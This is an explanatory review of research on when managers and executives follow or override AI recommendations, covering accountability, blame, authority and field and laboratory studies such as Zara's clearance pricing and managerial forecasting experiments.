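# When organisations act on AI recommendations: the effects of decision level and accountability

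## What it means to act on an AI recommendation

Many organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) systems that propose a course of action and leave the decision to a person. Retailers use them to set prices, courts to decide whom to release before trial, and human resources (HR) departments to choose among applicants. The person can accept or reject the proposal, and usually answers for the result either way. Economists, psychologists and management researchers have studied what influences that choice. It depends on the system's accuracy, but also on the kind of decision, the person's place in the hierarchy and who may later ask for an explanation.

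Suppose a manager at an insurance company needs a new team leader for customer service. The company's HR software scores twelve applicants from their CVs and test results, and sends her a ranked list with a recommendation to offer the job to the top applicant. No offer goes out until she signs. She has read some of the files and thinks the third-ranked applicant would do better.

### Recommendations, decision levels and rank

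An AI recommendation proposes an action to a person who can accept or reject it. A prediction only estimates what will happen, for example that an applicant has a 70 per cent chance of staying for two years. Turning a prediction into a recommendation requires a judgement about what the company wants, such as whether long service matters more than sales, or how much risk it will take on an unusual candidate. By the time a manager receives a ranked list of applicants, someone has already made that judgement, perhaps without noticing. Even a ranking that shows only predictions works as a recommendation where managers normally approve the applicant at the top.

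Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, makes the same distinction for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Predictions are inputs to a decision, whereas these models recommend actions and give reasons for them. Park argues that a manager short of time is close to delegating her judgement when she receives a ready-made action with a plausible justification. Some of that judgement may come from the vendor rather than her own company, because vendors train commercial models towards values they choose before selling access, and customers cannot undo that training by rewording their questions. Park compared versions of one publicly available model before and after such training, and found that the trained version was much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances justified a change.

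Decisions also differ in level. Signing off one team leader is an operational decision, meaning it is routine and short-term. Deciding how many team leaders the department can afford next year is tactical because it concerns resources over the medium term. Deciding whether the insurer should run its own customer service at all is strategic because it sets long-term direction.

Rank, the decision-maker's position in the hierarchy, is separate from decision level. A chief executive who picks her own assistant is making an operational decision at the highest rank. Because senior people make most strategic decisions, an effect of rank can easily be mistaken for an effect of level, so a study has to vary the two separately to distinguish them. Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, varied the level by giving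 four language models 30 business scenarios across the strategic, tactical and operational levels. They found that clearing up ambiguities in the question improved the quality of the advice at every level, but they did not test what managers of different rank would do with that advice.

### Adherence, override and the weight of advice

A manager adheres to an AI's ranking of job applicants if she offers the job to the applicant at the top, and overrides it if she offers the job to the applicant in third place. A company can count these choices and report an adherence rate for each manager or department.

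Counting works less well when the advice is a quantity, because people often go part of the way. Researchers then use the weight of advice, which measures how far a person moves from a first estimate towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the manager expects her team to need 100 hours of overtime next month. The software recommends 140, and she settles on 110. She has moved 10 of a possible 40 hours towards the advice, so the weight is 10/40, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it fully. The measure requires her to commit to a first estimate before she sees the advice, which few workplaces ask people to do. It is also undefined when the advice and the first estimate are the same.

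Ozturk Birim and colleagues cite studies that put the average weight of algorithmic advice in managers' decisions at between 0.25 and 0.30. Very different behaviour can produce the same average. It would be 0.25 if four managers each moved a quarter of the way from their own estimate to the software's, or if three ignored the advice and one copied it. No single weight is correct in every case. If a manager and the software were equally accurate and their errors were independent, a weight of 0.5 would give her the best results on average. She should give more weight to much better software, and almost none to software that relied on last year's staffing figures.

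### Why an adherence rate does not show good judgement

Automation bias means relying on a system's output instead of checking for oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024) describes two types of error that it leads to in the context of hiring. A person makes an error of commission by following wrong advice. For example, the software might misread a date and credit the top applicant with ten years of experience instead of one, and the manager might approve the hire even though the correct CV is on her desk. In an error of omission, she misses a problem because the system missed it. If the job requires a licence that the software does not check for, she might not think to check either, because no warning appears.

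Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject an algorithm's advice even though the algorithm is at least as accurate as the alternative. The accuracy condition is essential because a manager who overrides a bad system is doing her job. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach cite earlier work in which people relied less on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. That reaction is sensible if the mistakes show that the algorithm is worse than the person, but it leads to more errors if the person makes more mistakes than the algorithm.

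An adherence rate does not show why a manager followed or rejected recommendations. A manager who follows 95 per cent of them may have read every file and found the software nearly always right, or she may have accepted them without opening the files. A rate of 60 per cent could come from careful correction or from a general dislike of taking instructions from a computer. It could also come from selective adherence, which means accepting advice when it fits a stereotype and questioning it when it does not. In that case, the manager's overrides would make the outcome less fair.

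An online experiment with 260 people by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach shows that people's edits to AI recommendations can be a poor guide to whether they have noticed a bias. Participants pre-selected job applicants using scores that appeared to come from an algorithm, and they could edit the scores. The group whose scores were biased against some applicants made more changes than the group with unbiased scores, yet direct questioning showed that about 60 per cent of its members had not noticed any bias. Participants with a more negative attitude towards the people they were judging were more likely to miss it.

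Relying on an AI recommendation can be worthwhile even when it causes some errors. *Automation* compared people's performance on identical events with and without an automated decision aid. Those with the aid missed problems that it failed to flag, but did modestly better on all the other events. To judge whether reliance is worthwhile, a company would need to know how often the manager is right when she follows the recommendation, how often she is right when she overrides it, and what would have happened had she done the reverse. In hiring, the company usually can't know the last of these, because nobody observes how the rejected applicants would have performed.

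### Accountability: to whom, when and for what

Accountability is the expectation of having to justify a decision to someone who can reward or punish. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed a large body of research on judgement and asked when accountability reduces people's biases, has no effect on them or makes them worse. All three happen, so calling for "more accountability" over AI is not enough by itself. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers break accountability down into who must answer to whom, for what, under which ground rules and with what consequences.

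Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people for their positions on four disputed policies, including capital punishment and affirmative action. Some participants were promised confidentiality, while others expected to justify their views to another person, described as liberal, as conservative or not at all. Participants wrote down their thoughts either before or after taking a position. Those who knew the listener's views and had not yet taken a position tended to shift towards those views. Those who did not know the listener's views thought in a more complex and self-critical way, apparently to prepare for objections from any side. Accountable participants who had already taken a position put most of their effort into defending it.

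The insurance manager could face any of these conditions. If her director bought the HR software and praises it at every meeting, she knows what her audience thinks, and signing is an easy way to agree. If she expects questions from a panel and cannot guess its opinion of the software, she has a reason to go through the files. If she has already told her colleagues that the third-ranked applicant is the right choice, she will look for arguments to support that choice.

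Giving an opinion on capital punishment is quite different from making a personnel decision, and the participants' careers did not depend on their answers. But a later study, *Do the Right Thing*, took professional staff from advertising agencies through a simulated meeting about an advertisement. There too, accountability sometimes pushed people towards information that was acceptable to the colleagues they felt they had to answer to, rather than the most accurate information.

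The timing of accountability matters because people tend to defend decisions they have already made. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, a co-author of much of this research, told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. He called the form that does help "predecisional accountability to an unknown audience". People have to learn before they decide that they will answer to someone whom they respect and whose views they do not know, and they must feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done. If a company announces an audit of hiring decisions after a manager has signed off on one, she is likely to argue for the decision she made.

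A manager who appoints a team leader can be held accountable for her process or for the outcome. Under process accountability, her superiors judge how she decided, including whether she read the files, compared the applicants on the same criteria and recorded her reasons. Under outcome accountability, they judge how the new team leader turns out. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) report in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* that laboratory experiments mostly favour process accountability. It makes people search for information more thoroughly, judge probabilities better and put less money into failing projects. In one set of experiments, outcome accountability led to better performance on tasks that call for holistic judgement and worse performance on simple analytical tasks.

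Outcome accountability and process accountability both go wrong in practice. Tetlock and Mellers describe how division managers at the food company H. J. Heinz, whose bonuses depended on yearly increases in earnings, made earnings rise by shifting shipment dates and paying early for services. Process accountability can become a routine of completing forms that nobody uses.

Patil and colleagues caution that in most of the experiments, participants did not know which procedures their evaluators considered good, so they looked for a way of deciding that they could defend to anyone. Real organisations tend to publish the approved procedure. When people know it, process accountability may only lead them to conform, even to a defective practice. If a company's hiring policy includes "consult the ranking", following the ranking is the easiest course to defend, and a manager under strict process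 accountability could end up checking less. Outcome accountability has a different risk. Patil and colleagues describe a 1986 experiment in which people who had to answer for their accuracy were less likely to use a simple statistical rule that the experimenters had given them. Their search for something better could be called ingenuity or algorithm aversion, depending on whether it succeeded.

An AI system can also weaken people's sense of accountability. *Psychological pathways to responsible generative AI decision-making among teachers* argues that in schools, if nobody has said who checks the output, a teacher can fall back on "the model suggested it" and feel less answerable for the decision.

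### Formal and real authority

The manager's signature gives her the right to decide, but she may not control the decision. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over the decision "real authority". In their model, a superior has formal authority and a subordinate proposes projects. Both can spend effort on finding out what the projects are worth. If the superior has informed herself, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the subordinate proposes. If she has not, overruling him would mean picking a project without knowing whether it is very bad, so she does better to approve his proposal, provided their interests overlap to some degree. He then has real authority without formal authority. Superiors end up in this position when decisions are urgent, when they have too much to attend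 to, or when many people report directly to them. An overloaded superior who rubber-stamps proposals is making the best of what she knows rather than being lazy, although she will approve many projects she would have rejected with more time.

Park applies the distinction to AI, arguing that a system that determines which options a manager sees, and how the trade-offs look, can gain real authority while she keeps the formal sign-off. She also remains accountable, so she may have to answer for a choice she did not in substance make. Economists have since modelled whole hierarchies that include AI, in which authority can move up as well as down. The insurance manager's formal authority over the list gives her real control roughly to the extent that she knows about the applicants on it.

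### A simple model of blame

Now suppose that she does know the applicants. She might still override the software when it is more accurate than she is and follow it when it is less accurate. The following model illustrates why, using invented numbers.

The software's first choice has a 0.80 probability of being a good hire, and the manager's own choice in this case has a 0.85 probability. (Both applicants may be capable, so the probabilities need not add to one.) A bad hire costs the firm 100. The firm therefore expects to lose 0.20 × 100 = 20 if she follows the recommendation and 0.15 × 100 = 15 if she overrides it, so it would like her to override it.

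Her own stakes are different. If she follows the software and the hire goes badly, she can say that she used the approved system, and her blame is 20. If she overrides it and the hire goes badly, the mistake is hers alone, and her blame is 60. Her expected blame is therefore 0.20 × 20 = 4 if she follows the software and 0.15 × 60 = 9 if she overrides it, so she follows it.

| | Follow | Override |
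|---|---|---|
| Probability of a bad hire | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Firm's expected loss | 20 | 15 |
| Manager's expected blame | 4 | 9 |
| Manager's expected cost if being seen to follow costs 6 | 10 | 9 |

The result depends on the gap in blame. If the blame for a bad hire were 40 however she had arrived at it, her expected blame would be 8 from following the recommendation and 6 from overriding it, so she would override, as the firm wants. When the blame is 20 after following and 60 after overriding, she would have to be right more than about 93 per cent of the time for overriding to reduce her expected blame. A recommendation can also change the blame for a mistake in this way outside the model, and bail judges, who decide under public scrutiny, are a much-discussed example.

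Her director may also think less of her if she seems to let the software do her job. There is some evidence for this worry from workers whose superiors could see how much they relied on AI. If being seen to follow the AI carries a penalty of 6 each time, whether or not the hire works out, her total penalty for following is 4 + 6 = 10, compared with 9 for overriding, so she overrides.

The firm gets the decision it wanted here only because two distortions happen to cancel out. If the software improves until its first choice has a 0.90 probability of being a good hire, and her loss from being seen to follow it rises to 8, the firm's expected loss is 10 if she follows the software and 15 if she overrides it. Her own expected loss is 2 + 8 = 10 if she follows it and still 9 if she overrides it, so she rejects the better advice. An observer would call this algorithm aversion, though she may have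 no feelings about algorithms.

Accountability can also change her accuracy, which has been fixed so far. With the original numbers and no penalty for being seen to follow, suppose that an afternoon reading the files would raise her chance of picking a good hire from 0.85 to 0.95. She would then do better to override, with an expected loss of 0.05 × 60 = 3 instead of 4 for following. The firm's expected loss would fall by 15, from 20 to 5, but hers would fall by only 1, so she will read the files only if the effort counts for less than 1 on the same scale. A superior can change this by asking whether she read the files as well as how the hire turned out. If signing without reading them carried an extra penalty of 5, the afternoon would be worth up to 6 to her.

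The model thus predicts three ways that accountability can affect a person's response to an AI recommendation. She may check the recommendation, which makes her more accurate, when she expects to be asked how she decided and doesn't know which answer the people judging her prefer. She defers to the system when a mistake made by overriding it would have worse consequences for her than a mistake made by following it. She rejects the recommendation when the people judging her see reliance on the system as a weakness, and this becomes expensive for the firm once the system is more accurate than she is.

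## Line managers setting prices, forecasts and reported figures

Retail managers make the same kinds of operational decisions hundreds of times a season. The software records each recommendation alongside the manager's choice, and sales figures are available within weeks, so researchers can see when managers override the software and sometimes how much revenue that costs. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, cite a consumer electronics company whose experts were still overriding their inventory software more than 80 per cent of the time a year after its introduction. Their own study is about clearance prices at the fashion retailer Zara.

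### Clearance prices at Zara

Zara ends each season with a clearance sale of about 10 to 12 weeks. One manager for each country, supported by a small committee, decides the markdowns, usually every week. In 2008 Zara adopted software that forecasts demand and recommends the prices that should bring in the most revenue. A pilot in two countries raised clearance revenue by 5.8 per cent. Managers still made the final pricing decisions. Their pay rose with the revenue they generated, so Zara expected them to follow the recommendations voluntarily.

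Managers at Zara often did not follow the prices recommended to them. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca analysed the company's records from seven sales campaigns between 2010 and 2013, and counted a decision as adherence only if the manager confirmed exactly the recommended price. In the winter 2010 campaign, managers adhered in 61.0 per cent of cases in countries where Zara owned the stores, and in 46.4 per cent of cases in countries where a franchise company ran them. Because this measure treats a change of a few cents the same as halving the price, the researchers also measured the size of each deviation as a percentage of the recommended price. The average deviation, counting adherence as zero, was 11.6 per cent in own-store countries and 17.2 per cent in franchise countries.

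Managers who deviated usually set a lower price than the software recommended. Franchise managers went lower in 38.5 per cent of cases and higher in 15.1 per cent. Often the software recommended leaving a price unchanged, but the manager marked the product down.

These choices resemble what managers did before the software arrived. They checked weekly reports of stock and sales, and cut a price if the stock would outlast the clearance sale at the current rate of sales. They also liked to merge price categories. Under company rules, two sets of similar products that had reached the same price had to share all later markdowns, so each merger left one fewer price to set. Neither habit maximises revenue. Keeping a price high can earn more even if some stock is unsold at the end of the season, and the 2008 pilot had shown that merging categories quickly lost money.

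Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca found that the old rule still predicted overrides. In own-store countries, where managers overrode recommendations in 39.0 per cent of cases on average, each extra week that the stock would last raised the probability of an override by 0.9 percentage points. The effect in franchises was about the same. The researchers point out that managers can see unsold stock, whereas forecast revenue is an abstract number, and that the new software still displayed the old stock figures prominently.

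Having more prices to set had opposite effects in the two groups. Each additional category within a product group made own-store managers 2.6 percentage points more likely to deviate and franchise managers 1.5 points less likely, although the franchise result is statistically weaker. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that working alongside colleagues may explain the difference. Own-store managers all set their prices at Zara's headquarters in Spain, where they could compare themselves with one another and may have wanted to prove their worth when the work became harder. Franchise managers decided separately, in their own companies, and may have found it easier to rely on the software when the workload was heavy.

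The gap between 61.0 and 46.4 per cent can't be clearly attributed to accountability. Own-store managers worked at headquarters and had to use the software, though they could override it, while franchise managers worked for other firms, in other markets, and could ignore the software altogether. The workload result doesn't fit a simple explanation either, because it was the managers closest to headquarters who overrode the software more as the number of decisions grew.

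From summer 2011 Zara showed managers the revenue measure that the software was maximising, which is clearance revenue divided by the value of the initial stock at full price. This had no clear effect on average adherence. From summer 2012 the display also included the manager's own figure for the same products in the same week of the previous year, which made the current figure easier to interpret. Franchise adherence then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to own-store countries.

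Most of the gain came from the franchise managers who had adhered least. Adherence rose by about 15 points in the lowest quarter and fell by almost 5 points in the highest. Some of this convergence might have happened anyway, because managers with an unusually high or low rate in one period tend to move back towards the average in the next. Because Zara introduced each change everywhere at once, the researchers had to use own-store countries for comparison, although managers there had helped to design the new display. The researchers call these results preliminary. Average adherence stayed below 70 per cent even after both changes.

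### When overriding pays

Zara's revenue measure improved as adherence rose, but its records cannot show how a recommended price would have performed when a manager overrode it. They also cannot show whether a manager who confirmed the recommended price had changed her mind or had already planned to set it. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) addressed the first problem in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* by randomising who made the final decision.

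Their experiment took place at a car parts retailer. Its software flagged products for removal from particular stores, and managers called merchants could overrule it. For each of about 4,400 products, the company followed the software in a randomly chosen 15 per cent of the stores concerned and the merchant in the rest. The same part could therefore be removed from some stores and kept in others, which let the researchers compare the profits.

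The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent on average. They increased profits on products whose sales were still growing, but reduced them on mature and declining products. Kesavan and Kushwaha note that firms allow overrides because managers may have information that the software lacks. Managers are more likely to have such information about a new part with a short sales history. A merchant might know, for example, that garages have started to ask for the part, while the software has only a few months of low sales data. For an old part, the sales history already contains most of what she knows.

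*Automation, Decision Making and Business to Business Pricing* similarly reports that, in sales between companies, a pricing model usually produced higher profits than salespeople because it was consistent and could handle many cases. But human judgement was better for uncommon products and unfamiliar clients.

A company that knows where its managers add value can give them discretion there. The parts retailer could let merchants decide on growing products and have them follow the software on the others. If it instead set every merchant a target for following the software, it would discourage profitable overrides as well as costly ones.

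Neither retailer varied how accountable managers were for overrides. Researchers can isolate the effect of accountability only by varying it while keeping the task the same.

### Valuing a house to sell it or to report its value

In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023) used the accounting distinction between operating and reporting decisions. An operating decision, such as whether to sell a building, changes what a business does. Operating decisions in this sense can be made at the operational, tactical or strategic level. A reporting decision, such as what value to give the building in the accounts, determines what the business tells outsiders. Reporting decisions usually bring more accountability, because lenders, investors or regulators may question the figure.

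The researchers recruited 410 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid them one dollar each. Participants imagined owning a house. They looked at photographs, a description and the sale prices of comparable properties, then estimated its value. Some needed the estimate to decide whether to sell, and others to apply for a small-business loan. Everyone then received a second valuation, either from an estate agent or from an algorithm on a property website, and gave a final estimate. Some also learned that 90 per cent of the adviser's valuations came within $5,000 of the actual sale price.

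The second valuation was always 6 per cent below the participant's own first estimate, so the size of the disagreement was the same for everyone. The table gives the average weight of advice in each group.

| Adviser and stated accuracy | Deciding whether to sell | Reporting on a loan application |
|---|---|---|
| Estate agent, no accuracy rate | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Estate agent, 90 per cent accurate | 0.67 | 0.79 |
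| Algorithm, no accuracy rate | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Algorithm, 90 per cent accurate | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Participants relied more on the algorithm when reporting a value on the loan application (average weight 0.71) than when deciding whether to sell (0.59). At these weights, someone who first valued the house at $300,000 and then received the algorithm's valuation of $282,000 would end at about $287,200 for the loan application and $289,400 for the selling decision.

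Average reliance on the estate agent also rose, from 0.62 to 0.68, and the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. The contrast was clearest when participants had no accuracy rate. In that case, they gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.53 for selling and 0.72 for reporting, and the estate agent's advice a weight of 0.58 for both.

Aghazadeh and colleagues think this is because people value objectivity when others will examine their figures. A loan applicant benefits from a high valuation, so a lender may be less suspicious of a number that came from an algorithm. To check this, the researchers asked another 101 online workers to choose an adviser for the loan application. Of those whose goal was an accurate estimate, 63 per cent preferred the estate agent, while 54 per cent of those whose goal was an objective estimate preferred the algorithm. The difference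 is in the expected direction, but the statistical evidence for it is weak. Participants also thought humans were more prone to bias and algorithms more prone to error.

That second belief may help to explain how participants responded to the accuracy rate. Learning the rate increased reliance on both advisers for the decision whether to sell. For the loan application, it raised the weight of the estate agent's advice from 0.58 to 0.79 but left the algorithm's almost unchanged. Aghazadeh and colleagues had predicted this. They argue that people who expect scrutiny examine an accuracy rate more critically and notice that a 90 per cent rate implies mistakes, which they forgive more easily in a human. Participants may instead have already relied on the algorithm about as much as they were willing to. People in the same situation gave the estate agent's advice a higher weight, 0.79, but their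 limit may have been lower for an algorithm.

Caution could also explain part of the overall increase in the weight given to advice. The advice was always lower than the participant's first estimate, so someone afraid of overstating a value on a loan application could have moved towards it whatever she thought of the adviser. But if caution were the only cause, the estate agent's advice would also have gained weight when there was no accuracy rate, and it did not.

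The difference in accountability was also modest. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants' concern about justifying their use of the advice averaged 3.82 for reporting and 3.44 for selling. No loan officer would read the application, and nobody could lose a loan or a job. The researchers assumed in advance the direction of the combined effect of adviser, purpose and accuracy rate. Without that assumption, the effect only just reaches the usual threshold of significance.

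### A bad forecast and someone to blame

Managers may also take advice so that an adviser shares the responsibility if a decision turns out badly. *Managerial advice-taking*, by Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch, examined whether managers use human and AI advisers for this reason, even when they can see that the advice is poor.

A market research agency recruited 225 managers in Germany, Austria and Switzerland who had budget responsibility and supervised at least one employee. The researchers excluded those who failed questions about the instructions, which left 143. Each played the head of a business unit that makes walking aids and had to forecast next year's sales. All of them received the same recommended figure, but some read that it came from a human marketing expert and others that it came from an AI system specialised in forecasting.

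The adviser's forecast was poor because the researchers produced it with a formula that averages past sales and past forecasts, which lags behind when sales are growing. Before making their own forecast, participants could compare five years of the adviser's earlier forecasts with actual sales. They earned slightly more if their forecast was accurate. If it missed by more than 10 per cent, the board would question their competence and require a written justification of at least 200 characters.

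Some participants did not have to write a justification if they left the recommendation unchanged, however wrong it proved to be. Aschauer and colleagues call the adviser "blamable" in this condition. In terms of the earlier model of the insurance manager's choice, these participants could not be blamed for following the recommendation but could still be blamed for overriding it. The other participants had to justify a large error whether or not they had followed the advice.

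The researchers measured the adjustment, which is the difference between the participant's forecast and the recommended forecast, as a percentage of the recommended forecast. For example, changing a recommended 200,000 units to 210,000 is a 5 per cent adjustment. They could not use the weight of advice because participants gave no first estimate.

| Adviser | Managers | Average adjustment | Average forecast error |
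|---|---|---|---|
| Human, not blamable | 43 | 5.05% | 16.98% |
| Human, blamable | 23 | 2.76% | 18.40% |
| AI, not blamable | 44 | 5.18% | 16.96% |
| AI, blamable | 33 | 5.99% | 16.97% |

Managers treated human and AI advisers almost identically when the adviser could not take the blame. When a human adviser could take the blame, managers adjusted the bad forecast about half as much, and their errors were somewhat larger. When an AI could take the blame, managers could avoid the justification in the same way, but they kept correcting the forecast.

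A wish to avoid writing a justification cannot easily explain this difference, since the effort was the same in both cases. The managers also did not consider the human more competent or trust them more. Aschauer and colleagues infer that managers expect their superiors to find a human more convincing as a scapegoat. They found some support for this in a questionnaire that asked how comfortable participants felt interacting with the adviser, which they treated as a measure of the adviser's social competence. Among managers with a blamable AI, those who gave it a low social competence score adjusted its forecast by 6.85 per cent on average, compared with 4.48 per cent for those who gave it a high score.

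Aschauer and colleagues use the term algorithm aversion for managers' reluctance to follow an AI that they could blame. But here larger adjustments produced better forecasts, so managers who corrected the AI did what their company would have wanted. The harm came from leaving a human expert's bad forecast alone because he could take the blame for it. A company with a poor forecasting system might benefit if its managers doubt that they can blame the system for errors. With a good system, the same doubt would make them change forecasts they should leave alone.

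The evidence for the difference between human and AI advisers is tentative. The interaction had a p-value of 0.059, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the effect of social competence had a p-value of 0.071. Only 23 managers remained in the group with a blamable human adviser. If the blamable condition was harder to understand, the comprehension questions may have removed more people from it and left groups that differed in other ways. The researchers acknowledge that having to write a 200-character justification is a very mild threat compared with losing a promotion.

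Another result is hard to reconcile with this explanation. Managers felt less responsible for the forecast when the adviser was blamable, whether it was an AI or a human, so they seem to have shifted some responsibility to the AI. Managers may have doubted that a superior would see it the same way, but the experiment did not measure what they expected a superior to think.

### Does accountability reduce the use of AI?

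*Artificial Intelligence in Managerial Decisions* (2022) reports two experiments from the University of St. Gallen, which suggest that managers who felt highly responsible for a marketing decision were less willing to accept an algorithm's recommendation. Their willingness to accept a human's recommendation did not depend on how responsible they felt. The second experiment linked the effect to a sense of ownership, the feeling that a decision is one's own.

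Feeling responsible for a decision is different from having to justify it to someone. A marketing manager can feel that a campaign is hers even if nobody will ask about it, and she can face a hostile review of a campaign she inherited and never liked. The St. Gallen result might therefore come from a reluctance to use software for work people regard as their own, which would reduce the use of AI even when no superior is involved.

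The house-valuation experiment varied accountability more directly than the forecasting experiment did, and people gave the algorithm more weight when they expected scrutiny. The forecasting experiment cannot show whether accountability raises or lowers the use of AI, because all 143 managers might have had to justify a large error. The researchers varied only whether following the adviser would excuse them.

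These studies do not show that accountability in general makes people use AI less, but they give more support to the narrower idea that it is hard to share blame with an algorithm. Even that may not hold everywhere. Aschauer and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment by Stout and colleagues in which people who expected to justify their travel arrangements preferred to delegate them to a software agent. It may be easy to defend leaving a travel booking to software, because the task is routine and has a clear standard, such as the cheapest suitable flight. Delegation is harder to defend when a sales forecast has embarrassed the board.

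Much of the disagreement between the results could come from differences in what audiences accept as a good reason. A lender worries that an applicant will exaggerate, so an impersonal valuation helps the applicant's case. A board that has just missed its sales target may want to know who was responsible, and a manager can answer that better by naming a respected marketing expert than by naming a program. This explanation would fit older research on accountability, in which people who knew their audience's views moved towards them. It remains a hypothesis because none of the experiments varied the audience's opinion of AI.

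The samples limit the conclusions too. Zara's country managers, the merchants at the parts retailer and the participants in the forecasting experiment were all practising managers. The first two groups made decisions with real money at stake, but nobody varied their accountability. Aghazadeh and colleagues varied accountability in an experiment with online workers and an imaginary house. They chose a task that ordinary people could understand, and participants rated their knowledge of house prices at about the middle of the scale. A finance director who signs a company's accounts has more expertise and far more to lose, and either difference could change how much weight she gives an algorithm.

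Which decisions managers have to explain can also affect how often they follow recommendations. Aschauer and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Fildes and Goodwin, which found that forecasters changed a recommended forecast less often, and by less, when they had to give written reasons for each change. Such a rule makes overriding more work than accepting, so it can raise adherence even if nobody reads the reasons. For the parts retailer, it might prevent some of the merchants' losses on old products and some of their gains on new ones. The company could test this by requiring a random half of its merchants to explain only their overrides and the other half to explain every decision, including acceptances.

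## Executives making strategic decisions

A retailer can learn within a season whether following its pricing software is profitable, but executives can rarely test AI advice on strategic decisions this way. Suppose the directors of the insurance company must decide whether to keep running customer service themselves or pay an outside firm to do it, and an AI system recommends outsourcing.

The insurer may face this choice only once in ten years. Data from other companies would be of limited help, because those companies had different customers, staff and contracts. The results of the decision would also be slow to appear. An outsourcing contract can run for five years, and by the time it ends a new competitor may have affected profits more than the contract did. Some of the directors who voted for the contract may also have left.

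The directors may not agree on what a good result would be. The finance director might want lower costs, while the sales director worries about losing customers and the HR director wants to save jobs. Zara had settled this question for its clearance sales by choosing revenue as the goal. At the insurer, any recommendation to outsource depends on the monetary value assigned to a job or a lost customer. A director may accept every forecast behind the recommendation and reject it only because they disagree with those values, which is not algorithm aversion.

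Directors also need a long time to find out whether a system gives good strategic advice. A system that picks the better of two options 70 per cent of the time would have a 47 per cent chance of getting three or fewer of five decisions right, while one that guessed would have a 19 per cent chance of getting four or five right. After five major decisions, which could take a decade or more, the directors would have little idea which kind of system they had. In practice they would know even less, because they would never see how the options they rejected would have turned out. The insurer has only one customer service department, so it cannot compare results the way the car parts retailer could across its stores.

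Directors also tend to see strategic advice late, after several people and systems have worked on it. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) describes how the decision can go wrong even if everyone has done competent work. An analyst at the insurer might estimate that outsourcing would save £4 million a year, provided the number of calls stays the same. An AI system summarises her analysis accurately, but a manager turns the summary into a one-page briefing that leaves out the condition. The directors then approve the outsourcing without knowing that the saving depends on the number of calls.

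Hill calls this loss of assumptions, doubts and dissent "qualification attrition". A long report can obscure a proviso that a short summary could keep, so brevity is not the cause. The problem is older than AI, but Hill argues that AI lets organisations produce and recombine such documents faster and in greater volume. Hill has not tested this theory. If it is right, the directors resemble the overloaded superior in Aghion and Tirole's model, who knows too little to overrule a proposal. Their approval would also be weak evidence of their opinion of the AI, because they might have read only the manager's briefing.

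### Identical advice, different choices

Despite these difficulties, executives sometimes trust AI advice on strategy. Keding and Meissner (2021), in *Managerial overreliance on AI-augmented decision-making processes*, gave 150 senior executives a hypothetical decision about investing in research and development. AI advice had a positive effect on the executives' choices and on how they rated the quality of the decision. They considered AI advice more trustworthy than human advice and assumed that a process involving AI was more structured.

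The researchers describe this as overreliance, but the investment was hypothetical and had no outcome, so the experiment can't show that the executives would have done better to trust the AI less. The executives did feel more confident in a decision when AI had contributed to it. If that happens in real companies, where outcomes may take years to appear, executives could remain confident in poor advice for a long time.

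In *The Human Factor in AI-Based Decision-Making*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, Meissner and Keding describe large differences between executives that an average can hide. They asked 140 senior executives in the United States whether they would invest in a new technology that could open up business opportunities. The executives all read that an AI system for evaluating such opportunities had recommended the investment, then said how likely they were to invest, how much money they would commit and how much input they wanted from AI.

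Executives with different ways of making decisions responded differently to this identical advice, and some invested up to 18 per cent more as a result. Rational decision-makers, who work through a problem in a structured way, were reluctant to give up control. Avoidant ones, who tend to postpone decisions, were happy to delegate to the AI. From such patterns the researchers distinguished three groups:

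- Sceptics do not follow the AI's recommendation. They want to understand the details before they commit money, and they distrust a system whose workings they cannot see. They may also overrate their own judgement.
- Interactors treat the recommendation as one source among several. They are willing to act on it but do not rely on it entirely.
- Delegators largely hand the decision over to the AI. This speeds up decisions and can break a deadlock, but delegators may also be using the recommendation as insurance in case the investment fails.

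It is unclear how far these groups reflect attitudes to AI. Everyone received a recommendation to invest, so an executive who dislikes AI and one who dislikes spending money on new technology would both have looked like sceptics. If the AI had advised against investing, the second executive would have followed its advice. Keding says in ESCP Business School's *To successfully integrate AI into strategic decision-making processes* that people show the same patterns of behaviour whether or not AI is involved. If so, an executive who delegates to an AI might delegate just as readily to a consultant.

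The idea that delegators use AI as insurance also fits poorly with the forecasting experiment by Aschauer and colleagues, in which managers kept correcting a bad AI forecast even when they could have blamed the AI. Both could be right if only some people expect blaming an AI to work, or if boards accept "the system recommended it" more readily for an investment than for a sales forecast. Meissner and Keding advise companies to stress that the executive remains responsible, and to have a colleague who is not involved in the decision question it. They did not test either measure, so their study cannot show whether these would change what sceptics or delegators choose.

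Norms outside the company may matter too. In *Reliance on AI in Augmented Strategic Decision-Making* (2026), Jelena Cerar, Dana Minbaeva and Phillip Nell gave 172 managers in seven countries a hypothetical strategic decision with AI advice. Managers relied more on the AI in "tighter" cultures, which have stronger norms and less tolerance for people who break them. In those cultures, government endorsement of AI increased their reliance further.

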